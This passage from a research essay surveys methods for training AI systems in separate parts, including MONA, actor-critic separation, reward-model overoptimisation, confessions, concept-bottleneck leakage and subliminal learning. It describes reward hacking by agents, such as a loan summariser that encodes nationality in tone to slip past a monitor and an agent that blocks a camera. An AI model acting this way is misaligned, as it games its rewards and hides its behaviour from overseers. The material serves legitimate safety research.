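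In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The model scored 1 point for matching the rewarded decision and −1 for not matching it, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score, and the ordinary agent exceeded it.

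The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

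The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while the MONA agent hacked in none and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it does more than steer exploration away from the hack.

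These environments were built to make multi-step hacking likely, and the two with language models had only two steps. The results show that cutting off later rewards can work where the later reward causes the problem, but not how often this would be needed in ordinary training.

### The price of an overseer's foresight

The approval has to come from a prediction rather than the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the loan summary's approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading it. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned. In the example with A and B, an overseer who played out the second step and reported its reward as approval would give A a 10 and B a 6, which restores the original incentive.

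In theory, MONA needn't reduce performance. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer won't approve a good action that they can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which top Go players took for a blunder but which turned out to be excellent. If A were a move like that, choosing B would lose 4 points of real value.

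Some loss of performance is tolerable in exchange for safety, but a poor overseer can make the agent useless. Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting hacking. His best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that rarely does anything has little chance to hack, so the result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe.

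Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in those systems, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current agents still often write code to fit the tests that grade them, or exploit the tests themselves. Many of these tricks take only one step, and MONA doesn't prevent one-step tricks. In the programming environment, for example, an agent could still copy the expected answers into its code at the second step.

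### Approved actions, unknown goals

MONA constrains what training rewards but doesn't determine what goal the trained model pursues. In a maze where every door is red, an overseer who approves each move towards the door will equally approve an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things. *MONA three month later*, an update from the same team, acknowledges that the method doesn't directly address goal misgeneralisation. MONA may help indirectly by reducing the incentive for models to learn hidden reasoning that makes them harder to monitor.

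Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted mesa-objective. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. Byrnes's objection to auditing single steps also applies here. A model could acquire preferences about the future because they help it earn approval.

### One network to judge, another to act

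Many reinforcement-learning systems already have two objectives, one for an actor that chooses actions and one for a critic that estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there. The difference between the reward that follows an action and the critic's estimate shows whether the action went better than expected, and the actor learns from it. Engineers often let the actor and critic share most of their network, because features such as the position of an enemy are useful to both.

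When the actor and critic share a network, the actor can come to depend on cues that are irrelevant to choosing an action. In a hypothetical game, two training levels begin with the same obstacle, so the right action in both is to jump. One has a blue background and ends five steps later, and the other has a green background and ends twenty steps later. If finishing earns 1 point and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, the starting values are 0.59 and 0.12. At the start, the critic can tell the two levels apart only by the background.

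If the shared features left out the background, the critic's best prediction for both levels would be about 0.36, with an average squared error of about 0.055. Including the background reduces the error to zero, so the critic's loss trains the shared features to encode the background. The actor may then learn to jump partly because the background is blue or green, and fail to jump when it is purple. With separate networks, the critic can use the background without adding it to the actor's features.

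Cobbe and colleagues addressed interference of this kind in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020). Their method, PPG, gives the actor and critic separate networks and alternates between two phases. In the first, each network learns its own task. In the second, the actor's network also learns to predict values, while a penalty discourages changes to its choice of actions. As Moon and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the second phase passes useful features from the critic to the actor.

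Raileanu and Fergus went further in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their method, DAAC, the actor's network never learns to predict values. It learns to predict how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, which tends to depend less on how long the level is. They tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, including CoinRun. These are average scores on unseen levels of four of the games, where PPO is a standard method with shared features:

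| Game | PPO | PPG | DAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 47.2 | 36.4 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

Both methods beat PPO in all four games, but complete separation wasn't always best. PPG was clearly the best on StarPilot, where passing some of the critic's features to the actor may have helped.

Size alone doesn't explain the advantage of separate networks. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a separated model outperformed a shared one that had four times as many parameters. After separation, the actor's features carried more information about which action had led from one state to the next and less about how successive states resembled each other, while the critic's features changed in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement learning to choose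 optimizers* (2026) adopted DAAC for an agent that has to work on unfamiliar problems.

This is good evidence that separating the two jobs can help an agent ignore accidental features of its training levels, but weaker evidence that it prevents the agent from learning the wrong goal. The unseen Procgen levels follow the same rules as the training levels, so an agent that runs right scores as well on both as one that seeks the coin. The actor and critic have different losses, but both losses depend on the same reward. If running right and approaching the coin always went together in training, a separate critic would value them equally and train the actor accordingly.

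### A reward model that an optimiser pushes too far

Developers often train a separate model to provide the reward, too. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. As with the hand-written planner and its trained predictor, this makes the objective explicit, so developers can test it by itself. But they can't test it on every answer that a strong optimiser might find.

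In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the effects of optimising against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated one "gold" reward model as the true standard and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

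For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly follows the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 1, the gold score is 4.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 7.4 when d is also 7.4. It falls to 4.4 at d = 15 and reaches zero at about d = 20, where all the improvement has gone. Beyond that, the model is worse than before training.

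The reward model goes wrong because optimisation changes which answers it has to score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The language model kept apologising, and training collapsed.

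The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward came from a list of criteria. On a different medical benchmark, its true score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. Having a separate reward model is not the cause, because the problem also occurs without one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), models that learned directly from people's preferences also got worse after too much optimisation, and the formula above fitted their results well.

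An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same number to every true score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Whether a reward model's errors do harm depends on whether they favour answers that the optimiser can reach.

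The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring do better in validation tests, but often lose that advantage once another model trains against them. Developers still can't reliably predict how much preference data they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data without finding a clear law for its effect, and calls accurate laws an eventual goal.

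Another proposed remedy, from the work on the apologising model, is to update the reward model during training, using the language model's internal activity, so that a fixed flaw is harder to exploit. This partly undoes the separation between the two models. It may keep the objective accurate for longer, but developers then have to test an objective that changes with the model it is supposed to judge.

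Over-optimisation is mainly a failure of the base objective, so inner alignment wouldn't prevent it. A separately trained reward model gives developers an objective they can examine and correct, but it doesn't determine what objective, if any, the model trained with it learns.

### One model with two rewards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to separate objectives inside a single model. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a "confession" when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer did so and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

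For example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put the required word counts in brackets after them, which could mislead a grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had broken them in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't recognised.

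*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to an anonymous tip line, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The model can earn a reward for reporting its own misconduct and still keep any reward the misconduct earned. If confessing reduced the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to conceal its misconduct. The reward for confessing must also not reinforce the answer, because training could then strengthen hacks that gave the model something to confess. MONA blocks the same kind of effect between steps.

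But the same parameters produce both outputs. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, one update for an answer y and a confession c to a prompt x would be

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big[\,R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + R_{\text{conf}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\,\big]$$

where η is the learning rate. Each reward multiplies only the gradient for its own output, so neither output gets credit for the other's reward. Both terms still change θ, and every change to θ can affect both outputs. For a small step, the confession term changes the log probability of the answer by η times the confession reward times the dot product of the two gradients.

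Suppose the answer and the confession share two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer and (1, −1) for the confession. The dot product of the gradients is 2 − 1 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a confession reward of 1, training on the confession makes that answer about 11 per cent more likely, although the confession's reward was not meant to affect it. If the confession's gradient were (−1, 1), the answer would become about 10 per cent less likely. There would be no effect at this scale only if the dot product were zero.

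Because the parameters are shared, training the model to confess honestly might also make its answers more honest, or practice at fooling the judge of the answers might make its confessions less honest. In a relevant OpenAI experiment, a weak model judged both outputs. The answers increasingly exploited the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all the model's failures to comply.

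In that experiment, dishonesty in the answers didn't spread to the confessions. Honest confessions also didn't prevent hacking in the answers, which fits OpenAI's description of the method as a way to reveal misbehaviour rather than prevent it. The experiments were small, and the result may depend on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the confession judge. A commenter in the discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that honesty will remain the easiest way. A more capable model might predict which false reports it could get away with, and a confession of "this is fine" can be as hard to check as the original answer.

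A confession also reveals a wrong goal only if that goal has led the model to break its instructions. A model that seeks red things has followed its instructions in every maze with a red door, and can honestly report that it did. Asking the model about its goal would help only if it represented the goal in a form it could report, and if the judge could tell a true description from a plausible but false one.

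Developers could separate the parameters as well as the rewards. For example, they could train the confession through its own adapter, as GRAFT does for hacking, and switch the adapter off while the model answers, so that confession training wouldn't change the answers. But the adapter would take its input from a model that other training kept changing, like the second weight in the two-weight example, and might have to relearn how to interpret that input after each change. A completely separate confessor would avoid this problem by reading only the text of the answer, but it would lose access to any information in the model that the answer left out.

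## Do run-time links and other channels undo the separation?

Blocking a gradient stops one part of a system from adjusting another through the backward pass, but the parts can still affect each other through other channels. They can exchange messages while working for a shared reward. An interface meant for one kind of information can carry another kind. Developers, or an outer training loop, can select whole systems by their results. One model can produce the data another learns from. Researchers have tested each of these four channels, mostly for reasons unrelated to mesa-optimisers.

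Parts of a model must exchange information to be useful together, so an open channel isn't a fault in itself. A planner, for example, has to know where the door is. The specific worry for inner alignment is that a channel might lead parts that learned separately to work towards the same wrong objective.

### Messages under a shared reward

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tested whether agents can invent a code for communicating. Each agent saw only part of the situation, all received the same reward, and the messages had no meaning at the start.

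They compared reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). In RIAL, an agent chooses a message like any other action, by estimating how much reward will follow, and no gradient passes between agents. In DIAL, messages are real numbers during training, and a gradient passes back from the receiver's error to the sender, indicating how the message should change. After training, DIAL's agents can send only 0 or 1.

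One test was a riddle in which a warden picks a prisoner at random each day and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch, and can announce that every prisoner has visited the room. The reward is 1 for a correct announcement and -1 for a false one. The switch is the prisoners' only means of communication.

With three prisoners, both DIAL and RIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, whether the agents shared a network or had separate ones. With four, DIAL with a shared network did best, and RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. The riddle is much harder with four prisoners because, by the paper's formula, each agent has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, compared with 4¹⁰⁹² for three.

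In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL's failed to learn.

Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a simpler game. The sender and receiver each see a random bit, the receiver chooses an action, and the reward is 1 or −1 depending on both bits and the action. Until the receiver responds to the message, every message earns 0 on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. The receiver also has no reason to respond to a message that means nothing. DIAL avoids this deadlock because its gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the good and bad outcomes don't cancel out.

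Cutting the gradients between agents made it harder for them to learn a shared code, and sometimes they failed to learn one. Three separate networks still learned one from the reward alone, however. Results from these small networks are weak evidence about language models, which already share a language.

The agents in these games used the channel as intended, to earn a reward their designers had chosen. But if a shared reward has a loophole that takes two agents to exploit, both are rewarded for exploiting it, whether or not gradients pass between them. The hidden nationality cues in the previous section's loan experiment were a similar case, except that one model both wrote and read the message.

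### Leakage through an interface

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier whose developers choose what passes between its two parts. The first part, the concept predictor, might score a photograph of a bird on named concepts such as "black wings". The second, the label predictor, identifies the species from those scores alone. A person can check the scores and correct any that are wrong.

Developers can train such a model in three ways:

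| Training | What the concept predictor learns from | What the label predictor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Correct concepts, and errors in the final answer | The concept predictor's scores |
| Sequential | Correct concepts only | The finished concept predictor's scores |
| Independent | Correct concepts only | Correct concepts, as 0s and 1s |

Joint training passes a gradient between the two parts, while sequential training blocks it, as a stop-gradient would. Independent training also blocks the gradient, and it never trains the label predictor on the other part's output.

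Leakage occurs when the scores carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. Earlier work had suggested that training the concept predictor separately would reduce it. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found leakage under sequential training too. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers had removed all the fours and fives, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A label predictor with only that information would be right half the time, but theirs was right 69 per cent of the time.

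The concept predictor output a soft score, which is a probability rather than a yes or no. For example, it might give a 1 a 0.002 probability of being a four, and a 6 a 0.010 probability. Both scores mean "no", but the label predictor can learn that the lower one goes with odd digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores compress the image into fewer dimensions but preserve some of its structure. The label predictor learned to use that structure to tell odd digits from even ones, although nobody had trained the concept predictor to help with this task.

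With joint training, the concept predictor can also learn to put extra information into its scores. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but its interface had scores for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer in half of cases, and in the rest the model has to guess, so a model using only their true values can be right in at most 75 per cent of cases. Jointly trained models exceeded 90 per cent when the concept loss had a low enough weight.

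*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared the training methods on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. "Hard" means the label predictor receives only 0s and 1s.

| Training | Photographs with every concept right | Photographs with the species right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
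| Joint, concept loss weighted 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, concept loss weighted 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, concept loss weighted 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Independent, hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |

When the concept loss had a weight of only 0.01, the model almost never got every concept right but still identified most of the birds. Its concept scores largely no longer represented the concepts they were named after. The hard model did well on both measures, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Havasi and colleagues gave it a larger label predictor.

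Correcting the concepts by hand helped the independent and hard models, but it quickly made the sequential and joint models worse because it overwrote the extra information they relied on.

The independent model also passes soft scores when it is in use, so its run-time link can carry as much information as the sequential model's. But its label predictor was trained on 0s and 1s, so it couldn't learn what small differences between scores might mean. This suggests that a run-time link does much less harm if the receiving part wasn't trained on what the link carries.

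In these experiments, the leaked information helped with the task the developers had set. Leakage made the interface harder to inspect and correct, but there is no evidence that it gave either part a new objective.

### Selection outside the gradient

Training that ignores future rewards should give an agent no reason to sacrifice reward now for more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this still holds when an outer process selects among the trained agents. In their game, an agent repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

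| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that cares only about the immediate reward should defect, so defecting is the desired behaviour in this test, and cooperation is a sign that future rewards have influenced the agent.

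Under ordinary short-sighted training, agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes all the learning rates. The rewards and the inner training rule stayed the same, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Some agents scored better because they had cooperated earlier, so the outer loop copied them.

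This happened even when the outer loop ran after every step and used only the latest reward. An agent that tends to cooperate has probably just cooperated, which raises its current reward. A similar correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, agents trained only on immediate rewards cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agents couldn't observe their previous choice, so they couldn't separate its effect from the effect of their current choice. Removing future rewards from the training formula therefore doesn't always make an agent short-sighted.

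Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner between parallel copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, but cooperation remained as high as 20 per cent in some small populations with very frequent selection.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where a system recommended articles and had to predict which ones users would click. It could improve its score by predicting better, or by changing who used the service and what they liked. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, but the users and their interests also changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60 per cent.

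These results support the earlier objection that selecting whole systems by their performance can undo short-sighted training. They don't show how much selection a large model would need, because the policy in the cooperation game was a single adjustable number, which a few rounds could easily change. A policy that simple also can't contain an internal search or an explicit objective, so selection restored behaviour that served the wrong incentive without producing a mesa-optimiser.

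### Traits that pass through training data

Separately trained models can also influence each other through data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in the required number format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

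They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model and less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

The traits passed reliably only between models that started from the same or very similar parameters. A student built on a different model generally didn't acquire them. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, didn't pass on the traits either. This suggests the numbers had no hidden meaning that any reader could pick up.

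An invented example shows why shared starting parameters matter. Suppose that raising one parameter makes a model like owls more and also shifts its choice of numbers. A developer trains the teacher to like owls, which raises this parameter and shifts the numbers as a side effect. A student with the same starting parameters learns to imitate the shift by raising the same parameter, so it also comes to like owls. In a model with different starting parameters, the change that produces the same shift in numbers might reduce the liking for owls or have no effect on it. Cloud, Le and colleagues prove more generally that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

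The finding matters for training in parts because developers often build several components from one pretrained model. If a planner and a checker start from the same model, and the planner writes training examples for the checker, the checker could acquire the planner's bad tendencies from examples that look harmless. Building the two from unrelated models should greatly reduce this risk, but it requires a second pretrained model. Stricter filtering may not help, since the experiments already used data with every visible reference to the trait removed.

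Of the four channels, this one has the clearest evidence of passing on something undesirable. The student picked up a tendency to give bad answers, but the researchers didn't establish that it had a stable objective or searched for ways to pursue one.

### Narrowing the interface

Developers can limit what passes between parts by rounding every score to yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues tested how much this helps by inventing meaningless concepts, each of which split images of digits into two groups at random. They then used these concepts to predict whether each digit was odd or even, where guessing would be right half the time.

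| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding removes some of the unintended information, but enough yes-or-no values can still reveal a lot about an image. Repeated messages have a similar effect. In Foerster and colleagues' digit game, each message was a single bit, but four messages have 16 possible combinations, enough to distinguish ten digits. A limit on information flow therefore has to cover everything the parts exchange during a task, not just the size of one message.

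Rounding messages after training can also break a code that depends on finer values. Foerster and colleagues prepared their agents for rounding by adding noise to the messages during training, which pushed the values into two clearly separate groups. With enough noise, a message could reliably carry only about one bit. The noise that imposed this limit was also essential for successful training.

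More often, narrow interfaces reduce performance. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), independently trained models with hard concepts perform worse because their parts can't communicate during training. Performance drops most when the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers given only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled values in its interface identified 73.3 per cent.

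Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. The 73.3 per cent model had an extra term in its loss, which measured how well it identified birds when its concept scores were replaced with the correct ones. This encourages the model to use the named concepts for what they describe and the additional values for everything else. Correcting its concepts by hand then improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species matched those of an independent model. The average was 4.5 for two independent models and 2.0 for a leaky model without the extra term.

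This is good evidence that a wide interface can remain correctable, but weaker evidence that it would exclude a wrong objective, because nobody knows what the 500 unlabelled values represent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model rely on accidental cues, as the door detector relies on redness, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks and doesn't try to disprove it.

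Havasi and colleagues took a stricter approach. Their model predicts hard concepts one after another, so that they can be consistent, and puts missing information into a separate set of binary values. Developers can leave those values out when they need an answer based only on the named concepts. When the concepts were incomplete, the model was about as accurate as a jointly trained one. But by their reported training times, their model took nearly six times as long to train on the bird task and about 19 times as long on a simpler hospital task.

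### Modules that don't specialise by themselves

Some networks have no named interface but contain several modules, and training decides how much each one contributes to an answer. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether each module in such a network takes on a distinct job without further help, using about 20,000 models on artificial tasks. Each input had a label showing which of 2 to 32 rules applied, and each modular network had as many modules as there were rules.

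Researchers compared undivided networks, networks that learned how to use their modules, and networks in which the researchers had assigned one module to each rule. The networks with assigned modules usually performed best. Those that learned how to use their modules beat the undivided networks, but often only by a small margin. Many of them didn't specialise properly, with some modules going almost unused while others handled several rules. This problem got worse as the number of rules increased.

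One of their measures of the problem is

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

where R is the number of modules and p(m) is the share of the work that module m does. With four modules that each do a quarter of the work, C is 0. If one does nothing, C is 1, however the others divide the work. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the modules have specialised, because all four could contribute equally to every rule, so Mittal and colleagues measured specialisation separately.

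Training often failed to match modules to rules, even when the choice of module could depend only on the rule label. The networks could represent the perfect division, and the researchers generated new data at every step, so a lack of capacity or data doesn't explain the failure. This supports the earlier point that developers who want a particular division will probably have to impose it.

The study also gives some reason to doubt that divided systems must perform worse. When there were many rules, correctly assigned modules did considerably better than an undivided network. But the researchers built these tasks from separate rules and labelled every input, and real work rarely divides so neatly.

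### Penalising connections between modules

Developers can also encourage separation by penalising connections between modules during training. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha and colleagues, 2025) measures separation as the share of squared connection weights that lie within modules:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{\text{within modules}} w^2}{\sum_{\text{all connections}} w^2}$$

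If a network has two connections of weight 3 within its modules and two of weight 1 between them, S is 18/20, or 0.9. Removing the connections between modules would raise it to 1. Golechha and colleagues found that ordinary trained networks have heavily interconnected modules, so they added a loss term that rewards a higher S. The resulting networks were more modular and used smaller, more distinct circuits. The researchers tested the method on image classifiers, small transformers trained on arithmetic, and language models.

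Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a similar training method that encourages modules by penalising long connections, and found useful modules on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that encouraging separation in simple networks causes little loss of accuracy, but this is weak evidence about how much accuracy a large language model would lose.

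A penalty on weights discourages communication between modules but doesn't set a firm limit on it. Suppose a value of 5 crosses a connection with a weight of 0.01 and arrives as 0.05. If the next layer multiplies it by 100, the value is 5 again. Small leftover signals are also a problem for *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which trains different neurons to respond to different classes. The paper reports that neurons with activity close to zero can still slightly affect other classes, and it adds another penalty to reduce this. To set a firm limit on communication, developers would have to cut the connections, round the values or add noise, and each of these can also remove information the system needs.

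### How to detect a shared wrong objective

None of these studies shows separately trained parts coming to share a wrong mesa-objective through a run-time link. Most of them didn't test for this, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Bad behaviour in the combined system wouldn't be enough to show a shared wrong objective, because a planner with the right objective will still go to a red box if its detector labels the box as a door.

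Replacing one part at a time could help distinguish the two cases. Researchers could train a detector and a planner in mazes where all the doors are red, then replace the detector with one that identifies doors correctly and encodes its messages in the same way. If the planner then goes to blue doors, the old detector had been sending it wrong information. If the planner still goes to red things, it has learned something that the new detector doesn't correct. Researchers would then have to examine the planner's internals to tell whether it had learned an objective that it uses in its search or just a habit.

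To find out which channel was responsible, they could repeat the experiment under three conditions. In the first, the parts would meet only after training. In the second, the planner would learn from the detector's soft scores. In the third, an outer loop would also select the best-performing pairs. Starting the two networks from unrelated parameters, and training neither on the other's outputs, would make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation. If the planner acquired the wrong goal only when it learned from the soft scores, developers would have good reason to train the parts independently or round the scores. If it acquired the goal only with outer selection, a narrower interface might not help much, and developers would need to change how they choose between systems.
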